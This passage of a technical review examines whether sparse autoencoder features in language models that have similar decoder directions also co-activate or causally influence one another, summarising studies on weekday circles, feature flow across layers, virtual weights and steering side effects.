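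These numbers rule out chance, but they don't show that the match is close. With thousands of features, the score hardly varies by chance, so even a weak match scores many standard deviations above the chance level. Suppose 16,384 features are split into two equal groups by co-occurrence, and again by direction. If the two groupings are unrelated, their adjusted mutual information typically differs from 0 by about 0.00006. A score of 0.06 would be more than 900 standard deviations above chance, yet the groupings would agree on only about 64% of the features, compared with 50% for unrelated groupings.

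The lobes are also very broad. With two lobes, one is most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. Adding a third lobe mainly separates the prose into short messages and dialogue in one lobe and scientific papers in another. A feature for indented lines and one for the word "return" could both belong to the code lobe without ever taking part in the same computation.

The 256-token window makes this likely. On average, 41 of this SAE's features are active on a token, which gives 820 pairs per token and at most 209,920 different pairs across the window. A block that activates 1,000 different features contains 499,500 pairs, so most of its co-occurrences would be between features that never fired on the same token there. Two such features could still belong to one circuit, as in the verb-agreement example, but so could almost any other pair in the block.

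Li and colleagues also compared individual features with their nearest neighbours. Pairs with a higher cosine had a higher phi, but the relation was weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12. Many features in early layers respond to a single token, which makes them more like words, whose close neighbours are often substitutes. This may explain the weaker relation.

### How many features have a close neighbour

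Two other studies found much closer agreement, but not between features of the same SAE. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared two SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 small, one with 768 features and one with 1,536. Among pairs with a decoder cosine above 0.5, the similarity of the features' activations correlated with the cosine, with an $R^2$ of 0.87.

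Each pair had one feature from each SAE. Two SAEs trained on the same activations often learn the same feature, and these copies score high on both cosine and co-activation. The features in one pair had a cosine of 0.99 and fired strongly on the same inputs. Within a single SAE, a limit on the number of active features discourages copies, because a second copy takes a place that another feature could use. The high $R^2$ therefore supports using cosine to match features between SAEs, but not to predict which features of one SAE fire together. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares independently trained SAEs and treats decoder, activation and causal similarity as separate measures.

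Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, studied directions for 171 emotions in Gemma 2 27B instead of SAE features. Each direction was the model's average activation over stories depicting one emotion, minus the average over all the emotions. On the text that activated these directions most, the cosine between two directions correlated at 0.907 with how strongly they were active on the same tokens.

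Some of this agreement follows from the arithmetic. If the strength of a direction $u$ is its dot product with the activation $x$, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations, then the correlation between the strengths of $u$ and $v$ is

$$\text{corr}(u \cdot x,\; v \cdot x) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma\, u)(v^\top \Sigma\, v)}}.$$

If activations varied equally in every direction, this would be exactly the cosine between $u$ and $v$. Real activations vary unequally, so the result is informative, but a high correlation was likely from the start. SAE features have a separate encoder direction and a cutoff, both of which weaken the link between co-activation and proximity. Hollowell also found much of the geometry in the model's token embeddings, the fixed vectors it assigns to tokens before processing them.

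Within one SAE, pairs of features with a cosine above 0.5 can make up only a small fraction of all pairs. Even if each of 16,384 features had ten such neighbours, those pairs would be 0.06% of the 134 million total. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, plotted each feature's cosine with its nearest neighbour in public SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For 16,384 random directions in that model's 2,304 dimensions, this cosine would typically be about 0.08. The measured cosines were substantially higher, but few were extremely high.

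In some of these SAEs, between 10 and 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine similarity above 0.97. Michaud and colleagues examined these pairs in one SAE with about 262,000 features and found that one feature in every pair never fired in more than 250 million tokens. Many of the features that did fire responded to single digits or letters. The pairs with the highest cosine similarity in that SAE therefore had no co-activation, and Michaud and colleagues regard them as an artefact of training.

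An SAE for the image model Inception-v1 had many more close pairs. Michaud and colleagues suspect that it learned duplicate features, because its penalty on total strength does little to prevent them. Two identical features at half strength receive the same penalty as one at full strength. Duplicates would fire together and point the same way, so co-activation and proximity would agree, but only because the SAE had stored one feature twice.

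Related features can also be nearly at right angles. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) examines features that respond to informal language in several languages. At layer 9, their average pairwise cosine was 0.065, compared with 0.0007 for randomly chosen features. Though much higher than the random average, 0.065 still corresponds to an angle of about 86 degrees, so a search for close pairs would miss most of such a group.

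### Weekdays and months

In at least one search, grouping features by cosine similarity revealed groups that co-activation did not. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for properties that take up several dimensions, such as the day of the week. They grouped SAE features from GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B by decoder cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In both models, the days of the week and the months formed circles in calendar order.

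The simplest version of their method links every pair of features whose cosine exceeds a threshold, and each connected set of features becomes a group. The features in a group need not all be close to each other. For example, if seven features are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.62, features two steps apart −0.22, and features three steps apart −0.90. A threshold of 0.5 links only neighbours, but the chain of links still puts all seven in one group.

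The team also tried grouping features by Jaccard similarity, but found no groups as interesting as those from cosine similarity. The comparison was informal because they judged the groups by eye. Even cosine similarity rarely found a circle. Of about 2,000 groups in Mistral 7B, only the weekdays and the months looked clearly interesting.

Jaccard similarity would miss the relation between weekday features if they were alternatives, like coffee and tea, because features that never fire together have a similarity of zero, however closely related they are. But an SAE can also represent the same circle with features that fire together. In the second row of this table, four features point in directions 90 degrees apart around the circle, and the SAE reconstructs each day by adding up one or two of them.

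| Features covering the circle | Cosine between neighbours | Jaccard between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Seven, one for each day | 0.62 | 0 |
| Four, at right angles | 0 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

Cosine would group the features only in the first arrangement, and Jaccard only in the second. Engels and colleagues expected something closer to the first, because the sparsity penalty favours many features that each cover a small part of the circle over a few that must be active together. In Michaud and colleagues' experiments with artificial shapes, SAEs learned many such features when every point had the same strength. When the strength varied, as it does in real activations, extra features stopped helping at about two per dimension, which for a circle gives the four-feature arrangement.

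There is good evidence that the days themselves are alternatives. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations on the weekday at the end of each of 49,678 excerpts of web text. The activations formed seven clusters around the circle, with empty space between them. When the researchers moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, the model's output changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between.

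Gupta and colleagues also looked for inputs whose activations would fall between two days. Early hours shifted the activation towards the preceding day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had reported. But the shift was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases like "very rainy" shifted the activation by a similar amount. Sentences that were uncertain between two days, such as one about a flight that usually leaves on Monday and sometimes on Tuesday, mainly changed the activation's distance from the centre and did not place it between the days.

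These measurements are of the model's activations, not of SAE features. An SAE can rebuild the "Tuesday" activation from one feature or from several, even if the model represents Tuesday as a separate state. Although the weekdays are mutually exclusive, the weekday features in GPT-2 small tend to fire on several days, with different strengths. Jaccard similarity depends only on whether features fire, so it ignores the differences in strength that distinguish the days.

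Engels and colleagues' test does not settle whether the weekday circle is a "mixture". They use that term for a multi-dimensional feature that separates into parts that are never active together, like breeds of dog. Their score is the largest share of plotted activations that lie close to a single line. The weekday circle scored lower than typical groups, which suggests that it is not a mixture. But a line can pass through at most two of seven points on a circle, so seven mutually exclusive days would also get a low score.

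### The same concepts in SAEs of different widths

Changing the number of features in an SAE can reverse which pairs fire together and which lie close. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with coloured shapes. A small SAE might have three colour features and three shape features, so "blue" and "square" fire together on a blue square. A larger one might have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, only one of which fires at a time.

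In the small SAE, "blue" and "square" can be at right angles and still fire together. In the large one, "blue square" and "blue circle" never fire together, but both contain the blue direction. The cosine between them is 0.5 if colour and shape contribute equally and all six original directions are at right angles to one another. The model's activations are the same in both cases, but the large SAE has replaced co-activation with proximity, as happens in absorption.

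Leask and colleagues tested whether real SAEs combine features in this way by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The first SAE had 49,152 features. The second had 2,304 and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction, explaining 55% of the variance on average. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few others. Two features that share a part lie closer together, as words with shared contexts do, but they need not fire on the same text.

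Average co-activation also falls as SAEs get wider. Leask and colleagues' eight SAEs for GPT-2 small had between 768 and 98,304 features, but each used only 35 to 44 features per token. The average pair therefore fires together on roughly 2,000 tokens per million in the smallest SAE and about 0.2 per million in the largest, so a fixed co-activation threshold that selects many pairs in the smallest could select almost none in the largest.

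Proximity can fall with width too. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compares features for words that begin with different pairs of letters, such as "ab" and "ad", in two SAEs. Their median cosine was 0.14 in the SAE with 32,768 features and 0.008 in the one with 131,072. A word can't begin with both "ab" and "ad" whichever SAE is used, but the features for these properties were noticeably close only in the narrower one. The wider SAE also allowed twice as many active features, so width may not be the only cause.

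### Groups of features that cover a curve

Weekdays are one example of a wider pattern. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied properties that vary along a curve or surface (a manifold). In Llama-3.1-8B, these included temperature, colour, age and year. They distinguish three ways SAE features can cover a manifold.

In compact capture, a few features provide coordinates for the whole shape and fire together throughout it. In shattering, each feature covers a small region, so different features fire in different regions. In dilution, which lies between the two, several features cover each region, and the set that fires shifts as the value changes, with some overlap. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama-3.1-8B mostly showed dilution. Goodfire's summary of the work, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, shows one feature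 for cold weather at one end of the temperature range and another for extreme heat at the other.

Dilution makes co-activation and proximity unreliable measures of whether features represent the same property. Features for cold and hot weather both help to represent temperature, but they fire on different inputs and may point in quite different directions. Two features that both respond to mild weather may fire together often, so a group defined by high co-activation would contain only part of the temperature scale.

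Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of grouping features: the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, the correlation of their activation strengths, pointwise mutual information, the probability that one fires given that the other does, and a statistical method called an Ising model. They took the top three features for each of colours, weekdays and temperatures, and checked which measures separated the nine into the right groups. The conditional probability and the Ising model gave the clearest separation, while cosine similarity and correlation failed.

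The weekday result appears to contradict Engels and colleagues, who found the weekday features by cosine similarity. The two studies used different models and SAEs, and nine features are a small test. The choice of features may also have put cosine similarity at a disadvantage. Elsewhere in the paper, Bhalla and colleagues select features one at a time and remove each chosen direction from what remains to be explained. If they chose the nine this way, it would have favoured features with dissimilar directions.

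### Conditional dependence

The Ising model, from physics, can separate direct links between features from links that come from a shared topic. Suppose feature C fires on 100 of 1,000 tokens, all in legal text. Features A and B each fire on half of those tokens and on 1% of the rest, and they fire independently within each of the two groups. A and B then fire together on about 25 tokens, seven times as many as you would expect by chance, and their phi is 0.39. But once you know whether C is active, knowing whether A is active doesn't help you predict B.

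To fit the model, Bhalla and colleagues recorded each feature as $s_i = 1$ if it fired and $s_i = -1$ if it didn't. They then described the logarithm of the probability of each pattern of active features as

$$\log p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i h_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} s_i\, J_{ij}\, s_j.$$

The constant makes the probabilities of all patterns add up to 1. The numbers $h_i$ account for how often each feature fires on its own. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures the link between features $i$ and $j$ with all the others held fixed. If it is positive, the two features fire together more often than the rest of the pattern explains, and if it is negative, less often. In the legal example, the coupling between A and B is zero, although their co-activation is high.

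Negative couplings help to identify features that are alternatives to each other, which Jaccard similarity can't distinguish from unrelated rare features. Rare features seldom fire together even by chance, so it takes a lot of text to show that two of them do so less often than chance would predict. But suppose a third feature fires on the name of any day of the week, and the two rare features fire only on "Monday" and "Tuesday" respectively. If the two were independent among day names, they would fire together on about one in 49 of them, so a fairly small sample of day names would show that they don't.

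Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by the size of their couplings, whether positive or negative. In Llama-3.1-8B, this recovered the temperature and colour features and a group for political bias. It also found a group they had not looked for, about measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. In artificial data with 48 known shapes, the couplings matched the true groups best when the SAE used a moderate number of features at once. Bhalla and colleagues call the method a workaround because features that respond to several properties blur the groups.

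An exploratory analysis of a public SAE for Gemma 2 27B, with about 131,000 features, used regression for the same purpose. It predicted each feature's activation from the activations of others and kept the links that held in both directions. Across 30 random samples of text, 57,047 links appeared at least twice, and an estimated 3% of these were due to chance. Link strength correlated only weakly with the cosine between the two features.

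Only 302 links appeared in all 30 samples. Some joined features for possessive pronouns or forms of "to be", while the smallest groups were mostly near-duplicate features with high cosine similarity. The analysis covered only pairs that were already correlated, so it could refine the raw correlations but not find links absent from them.

A conditional link still describes which features fire, not what the model does with them. Conditioning can also remove links that matter for a circuit. If A affects the output only through C, and C affects it only through B, then A and B can be independent given C, even though all three are in the same causal chain.

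The studies disagree partly because they compare different units over different stretches of text.

| Study | Unit | Time window | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | SAE features, Gemma-2-2B | 256 tokens | Groups by phi and groups by cosine | Match far above chance, mainly by type of document |
| Leask and colleagues | Features from two SAEs, GPT-2 small | One token | Activation similarity and cosine | $R^2$ of 0.87 above a cosine of 0.5 |
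| Hollowell | Emotion directions, Gemma 2 27B | One token | Co-activation and cosine | Correlation of 0.907 on top-activating text |
| Michaud and colleagues | SAE features, Gemma-2-2B | One token | Cosine with nearest neighbour | In one SAE, neighbours above 0.97 never fired |
| Engels and colleagues | SAE features, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B | None needed for cosine | Groups by cosine | Circles of weekdays and months |
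| Gupta and colleagues | Activations on weekday names, Llama-3.1-8B | One token | Position around the circle | Seven clusters with gaps between them |
| Bhalla and colleagues | Nine SAE features, Llama-3.1-8B | One token | Five similarity measures | Conditional probability and Ising model separated the groups; cosine did not |
| Regression analysis | SAE features, Gemma 2 27B | One token | Conditional links and cosine | Weak correlation |

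## Intervention tests of proximity: do nearby features affect one another?

Most of the comparisons so far were between features of a single layer. An SAE computes all of these at once from the same activation, so none of them can affect another. Effects run from earlier layers to later ones, so researchers pair a feature with a nearby one in a later layer, remove the earlier feature and measure what happens to the later one.

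A feature can be expected to affect nearby features in later layers because its contribution stays in the residual stream. If a feature adds $3d$ after layer 7, and layer 8 adds nothing along $d$, then $3d$ is still there after layer 8. An SAE trained on the later activations will tend to learn a feature with nearly the same direction. Removing the contribution at layer 7 also removes what the later feature responds to.

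### Matching features from layer to layer

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched each feature in one layer of Gemma 2 to exactly one feature in the next, choosing the pairing that minimized the total squared distance between the SAE weights. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is $2 - 2\cos$, so a small distance means a high cosine. They also scaled the vectors by each feature's firing threshold, because activations get longer in later layers. Another language model then compared written descriptions of the matched features. It rated almost none of the pairs in the first layers as having the same meaning, and the share began to rise only after layer 10.

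In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) dropped the one-to-one rule. For each feature in the stream after a layer of Gemma 2 2B, they found the most similar decoder direction in three places: the stream before the layer, the output of the layer's attention component, which moves information between tokens, and the output of its MLP, which processes each token separately. If only the earlier stream has a close match, the model probably carried the feature over unchanged. If only the attention or MLP output has one, the layer probably created the feature. If the earlier stream and either output both have close matches, the layer probably modified an existing feature.

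Repeating the search layer by layer gives a graph of a feature's history. In one graph, which started from a particle physics feature at layer 24, the ancestor at layer 7 had a cosine of 0.82 with an MLP feature for datasets and only 0.30 with the best match in the earlier stream, a feature for dark matter. In another graph, a London feature led back to features for fashion. This fits an earlier finding that strongly activating the London feature makes the model write about fashion and exhibitions.

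These histories are guesses until someone tests them by intervening. Laptev and colleagues removed matched predecessors at layers 6, 12 and 18 and checked whether the later feature stopped firing. It did so much more often when they removed the closest match than when they removed one picked at random from the five closest. Proximity is therefore evidence of a causal link, even among close candidates.

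Laptev and colleagues found every candidate predecessor by cosine similarity, so their experiment could not find causes that point in other directions. There were signs that such causes exist. In most cases the later feature stopped firing only when they removed all its matched predecessors, and even then it was often as likely to keep firing as to stop. Even before any removal, it was most common for none of a feature's matched predecessors to be active.

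In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) tried decoder cosine similarity on GPT-2 small but dropped it because early results were "not promising". Instead, they linked features in adjacent layers by how similarly they fired over 10 million tokens. When they required a correlation of at least 0.95, more than half of the features had no counterpart in the neighbouring layer, and in later layers the share reached 80%. They also ablated a sample of the earlier-layer features. On average, ablation affected the later feature more when the two fired more similarly, but the relation was weak.

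Some of the features without a counterpart seemed to combine earlier ones. A layer 2 feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer 1 features both fired, one for the Baltic region and one for certain place names. If the model computes a feature this way, its direction need not resemble that of either earlier feature. Decoder matching is good at following features that persist across layers, but less suited to finding how the model builds new ones.

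### The same direction without the same effect

Two features with the same direction can also have quite different effects. Li (2026) tested this in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random starting points and matched their features by decoder cosine similarity. Li then ablated a feature and its match separately and compared the resulting changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

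Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the SAE's width. In a control, Li kept every decoder direction but reassigned the encoder vectors among the features. Every matched pair then had a decoder cosine of 1, but none passed.

Before the later layers act on it, the difference between the two ablations depends on three numbers:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho.$$

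Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the two features' strengths across all tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall strengths. The formula multiplies $c$, which measures proximity, by $\rho$, which measures co-activation. If the features are equally strong ($r = 1$), the error is at most 0.25 only when $c\rho$ is at least 0.875. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.99 and a $\rho$ of 0.8 fails with an error of 0.42, while a pair with 0.95 for both passes with an error of 0.20.

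This formula wrongly predicted the result at the model's output for at most 1.3% of the pairs in any setting, compared with up to 3.4% for a rule based on the decoder and encoder cosines.

### Triples of features in Pythia-160M

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) searched for links between layers without using feature directions, then checked how many of those links decoder cosine similarity would have found. They looked for triples of features, written $s + u \to t$. The state feature $s$ is active in the residual stream before a layer, the update feature $u$ in the output of that layer's MLP, and the target feature $t$ in the stream after the layer.

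Their main experiment covers layer 8 of Pythia-160M. They trained an SAE for each of the three places, with 33,024 features and 100 active per token, and recorded what fired over 20 million tokens. They then gave each triple an interaction score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[t \mid s, u] - \mathbb{E}[t \mid s] - \mathbb{E}[t \mid u] + \mathbb{E}[t]}{\text{std}(t)}.$$

The term $\mathbb{E}[t \mid s, u]$ is the target's average strength on tokens where both $s$ and $u$ are active. The other terms are its averages over tokens where $s$ is active, tokens where $u$ is active, and all tokens. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Suppose the target averages 0.2 over all tokens, 0.5 where $s$ is active and 0.7 where $u$ is active. If the two increases added, it would average 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0 where both are active, and the score would be 0. If it averages 3.0 there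 and has a standard deviation of 1, the score is 2.

The score still only describes which features fire, so Droste and colleagues tested the triples by ablation. On tokens where $s$ and $u$ were both active, they subtracted $u$'s contribution from the MLP output, recomputed the stream after layer 8 and measured how much the target's average strength changed. They called an effect strong if this average rose or fell by at least two of the target's standard deviations.

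Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88.0% of these, both the state feature and the update feature had a decoder cosine below 0.7 with the target, and in 62.1% both cosines were below 0.4. Searching for links by decoder cosine would have missed most of them at either threshold.

The update features that lay close to the target were much more likely to affect it. The last column is calculated from the counts that Droste and colleagues report.

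| Update–target cosine | Triples | Strong effect | Share with a strong effect | Share of all strong triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% | 5.9% |
| At least 0.5 | 5,855 | 3,876 | 66.2% | 10.2% |
| Any | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% | 100% |

Proximity predicted strong effects fairly precisely but missed most of them. Strong effects were almost five times as common among triples with a high cosine as in the full set, but only about one strong triple in 17 had an update feature that close to its target.

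A little algebra shows how an update feature can affect a target that it does not lie close to. The MLP's output is simply added to the stream. If $u$ has strength $f_u$ and decoder direction $d_u$, and the target has encoder direction $e_t$, removing $u$ lowers the target's reading, before the SAE applies its cutoff, by

$$f_u\,(e_t \cdot d_u).$$

Decoder cosine compares $d_u$ with the target's decoder direction, but the effect depends on the target's encoder direction, which can be quite different. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine of 0.57 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors in an SAE trained on text embeddings. For a target with that cosine, the most effective update feature would point along the target's encoder vector, so its decoder cosine with the target would be 0.57, below the 0.7 threshold.

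The state feature does not appear in this expression. It only determines which tokens count, so the ablation does not show that the target depends on both features. Droste and colleagues tested the state features directly in a smaller experiment. They ablated the state feature in each of the 4,096 highest-ranked pairs of state and update features and measured the effect on the update feature. The effect was strong in 91.9% of pairs, which is good evidence that state features can drive what the MLP writes, at least for pairs at the top of the ranking.

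A "strong" effect can be small compared with the target's usual strength. Features are inactive on most tokens, so their standard deviations are low. A target that fires with constant strength on 100 in 33,024 tokens, the average rate for these SAEs, crosses the threshold if it loses only about 11% of that strength. The counts also include each pair of update and target features once for every state feature that accompanies it, so a few influential pairs could account for many of the 38,125 triples.

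### How the choice of candidates limits the result

Testing every possible triple was out of the question, since three dictionaries of 33,024 features allow about 36 trillion. Droste and colleagues kept the 64 strongest features per token in each dictionary and ranked the triples on each token by

$$\left| f_s \cdot f_u \cdot \Delta f_t \right|,$$

where $\Delta f_t$ is how much the MLP changed the target's strength. They kept only the top triples for each token. This produced 199 million candidates, and minimum requirements for how often the features fired, separately and together, helped to reduce them to the 262,735 in the ablation test.

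The candidates therefore included only features that already fired on the same token, so the 70.2% success rate applies to pairs that are both close and co-active. The rate for close pairs in general would probably be lower.

The ranking also favours targets that the MLP changed. If a feature passes through the layer unchanged, $\Delta f_t$ is near zero and the triple drops out. Decoder matching is best at finding these links, so including them would probably make it look better than the 88.0% suggests. Nobody knows how many links the preselection discarded, so the figure applies only to the links that this procedure found.

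The result is weaker for a larger model, Google's Gemma-3-4B. Droste and colleagues used public SAEs for layers 21 and 22 and collected 231,198 triples, but ablated only the 30,000 highest-ranked. Of these, 12,139 had strong effects. Both cosines were below 0.7 in 53.6% of the strong triples and below 0.4 in 18.9%.

They also ranked the triples by update–target cosine. The top 30,000 on that list include 68.2% of the strong triples, compared with only 13.8% for a ranking by state–target cosine. This comparison is limited too, because they did not ablate the triples that appeared only on the cosine lists. Some of those may have had strong effects that the interaction score missed.

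The two experiments differ in the model, the layers, the SAEs and the share of candidates tested. Any of these could explain why proximity did better in Gemma.

### Virtual weights

The product $e_t \cdot d_u$ is an example of a virtual weight, the dot product of one feature's decoder direction and a later feature's encoder direction. Unlike decoder cosine, it is asymmetric. The virtual weight from A to B uses A's decoder and B's encoder, so it does not measure any effect of B on A.

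Close features can have a virtual weight of zero between them. In the earlier example with separate reading and writing vectors, A and B had a cosine of 0.9, but the dot product of A's reading vector and B's writing vector was zero.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use virtual weights to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller model with 18 layers. Their features come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. In their cross-layer version, a feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and each later one. The virtual weight from a source $s$ to a later target $t$ adds up the decoder vectors for the layers in between:

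$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} d_s^{(\ell)}\Big) \cdot e_t.$$

On any prompt, the source's direct contribution to the target through the stream is $V_{st}$ times the source's strength. The source can also affect the target through attention or other features.

Since virtual weights do not depend on the prompt, they could in principle provide a map of the model's connections that holds for every input. The problem is interference, because superposition gives almost every pair of features some virtual weight. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that makes the model name a game and found that many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

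Olah and colleagues used a toy model to study connections called interference weights. Many of these weights join features that never fire together, so even large ones have no effect on the model's usual behaviour, and there is little pressure during training to remove them. Similarly, Costa and Tolooshams found that SAE features that never fire together can keep a large overlap.

Co-activation statistics can help to filter these connections out. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each virtual weight by the source's average strength, giving more influence to tokens on which the target is strong:

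$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f_s f_t]}{\mathbb{E}[f_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

The name stands for "target-weighted expected residual attribution". Three invented pairs show what it does.

| Virtual weight | Average source strength, weighted by the target | TWERA |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 |

The new ranking removed the largest virtual weight because the features it connects never fire together. For the game feature, the ranking removed many unrelated connections and kept sensible ones, such as a link to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

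TWERA can also overcorrect. In the table, the pair with a virtual weight of only 0.02 ranks first, purely because its source is strong whenever the target fires. Ameisen and colleagues saw many extremely small virtual weights with high TWERA values, so the co-activation statistics were reordering the connections as well as removing bad ones. TWERA also handles inhibition poorly, because if one feature reliably switches another off, the two seldom fire together and their connection gets almost no weight.

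Another way to reduce interference is to study a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues selected the features that fired on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit addition problems. Most virtual weights between these features made sense. Features for one of the numbers fed features for combinations of final digits, which fed features for the sum.

Ablations give some support to this way of tracing connections. Ameisen and colleagues estimated how strongly one feature influences another on individual prompts by combining all the paths between them. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablating the earlier feature. The estimates take into account how active the features were on each prompt, so the correlation does not apply to virtual weights alone.

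### Interference weights in a one-layer language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured how much individual virtual weights matter. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a transcoder with 4,096 features. They then wrote out the about 331 million virtual weights between input tokens, positions, features and output tokens.

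They measured each weight in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a weight $w$ from a source with strength $f$ to an output token with probability $p$, they estimate it as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[f^2\, p(1-p)\big].$$

This is small if the source is rarely active, or if the output token is rarely plausible when the source is active. A weight's helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss from removing it. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. A weight with negative helpfulness is harmful, since the model predicts better without it.

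The model can complete "ACETYLCHOLIN" with a final "E". The last token before the "E" is "IN", and the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any output token points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight is harmful, but it does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" fell out of the top places and "E" rose to second.

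Some large weights are helpful. For example, a feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the pieces of Chinese characters that it should predict. Across the model, both helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, so size alone did not separate them. Effectiveness separated them better at the top of its range. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective were all helpful, but those in the middle were a mix of helpful and harmful.

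Many virtual weights were unnecessary. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss of 3.38 by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead raised the loss much more.

The remaining network was still complex. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Even counting only the clear cases, the network has tens of millions of helpful weights, many more than the original model has parameters. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the weights would account for 90% of the total helpfulness. But that estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many at once could have a different effect.

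Turner and colleagues conclude that filtering out interference is not enough to make the model's circuits readable, and suspect that part of the problem is how they divide the model into tokens and features. Their effectiveness measure gives results similar to the corrections in *Circuit Tracing*, so a better filter of the same kind may not help much. Effectiveness and helpfulness also require a great deal of computation for larger models.

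### Crowded directions and the side effects of steering

Connections that do nothing on ordinary text may matter when someone steers a model's output by adding a feature's decoder direction to the activations. Steering can activate a feature in contexts where it would never otherwise fire, alongside features it normally never fires with, so an interference weight between them could then have an effect. A feature with many close neighbours might be especially likely to interfere with others.

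*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tested whether statistics collected before steering can predict its side effects. Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models, using contexts where the features normally fire and others where they do not. The study measured collateral, the number of features in a later layer that changed noticeably, and stability, which is high when steering pushes the output in the same direction in every context. The predictors included decoder crowding, the average absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbours.

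The best single predictor differed from model to model.

| Model | Predictor | Outcome | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Decoder crowding | Collateral | 0.466 |
| Pythia-70M | Direct effect on output tokens | Collateral | 0.391 |
| Pythia-70M | Decoder crowding | Stability | −0.360 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Length of encoder vector | Stability | 0.350 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct effect on output tokens | Collateral | 0.464 |
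| Llama-3.1-8B | Length of decoder vector | Stability | 0.366 |

In GPT-2 small, features with crowded directions disturbed more of the later features, as the geometry would suggest. In Pythia-70M, features with more crowded directions tended to have less stable effects, but crowding was a poor predictor of side effects on other features. In the two larger models, other properties were better predictors than crowding.

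Duan then used the predictions to choose features. A model trained on some features ranked the others from "clean" to "messy", and Duan steered with features from both ends of the ranking on new text. In GPT-2 small, geometry alone picked out features with more stable effects (0.610 against 0.538, where 1 is perfectly consistent). These features also had less collateral for a given effect on the output, but that difference was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. In Gemma-2-2B, geometry alone did not significantly improve either outcome. In Llama-3.1-8B, it appeared to reduce collateral, but the result was not significant after correction.

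Crowding was a leading predictor in only two of the four models, GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M. The SAEs for those two models also had the highest crowding on average, while crowding was much lower in the SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Duan cannot say whether the models or the designs of their SAEs explain this pattern, because the four SAEs differ in both.

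## Intervention tests of co-activation: do features that fire together work together?

The best evidence for grouping features by co-activation comes from an experiment in which changing the groups' activity changed a model's answer. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, asked Gemma 2 2B for the main language of China. They switched off a group of features that had fired together on prompts about China and amplified a group from prompts about Nigeria. The model then assigned a 71% probability to "English", Nigeria's official language.

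### Steering with groups of co-active features

Deng and colleagues built the groups from prompts that state three facts and leave a fourth unfinished, such as the capital of China. At each token and layer, they kept the five most active SAE features. They linked two features in adjacent layers if their activation strengths across the prompt's tokens had a correlation above 0.9. They then dropped every feature that fires on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text, since these tend to be generic, and treated each connected set of the remaining features as a group.

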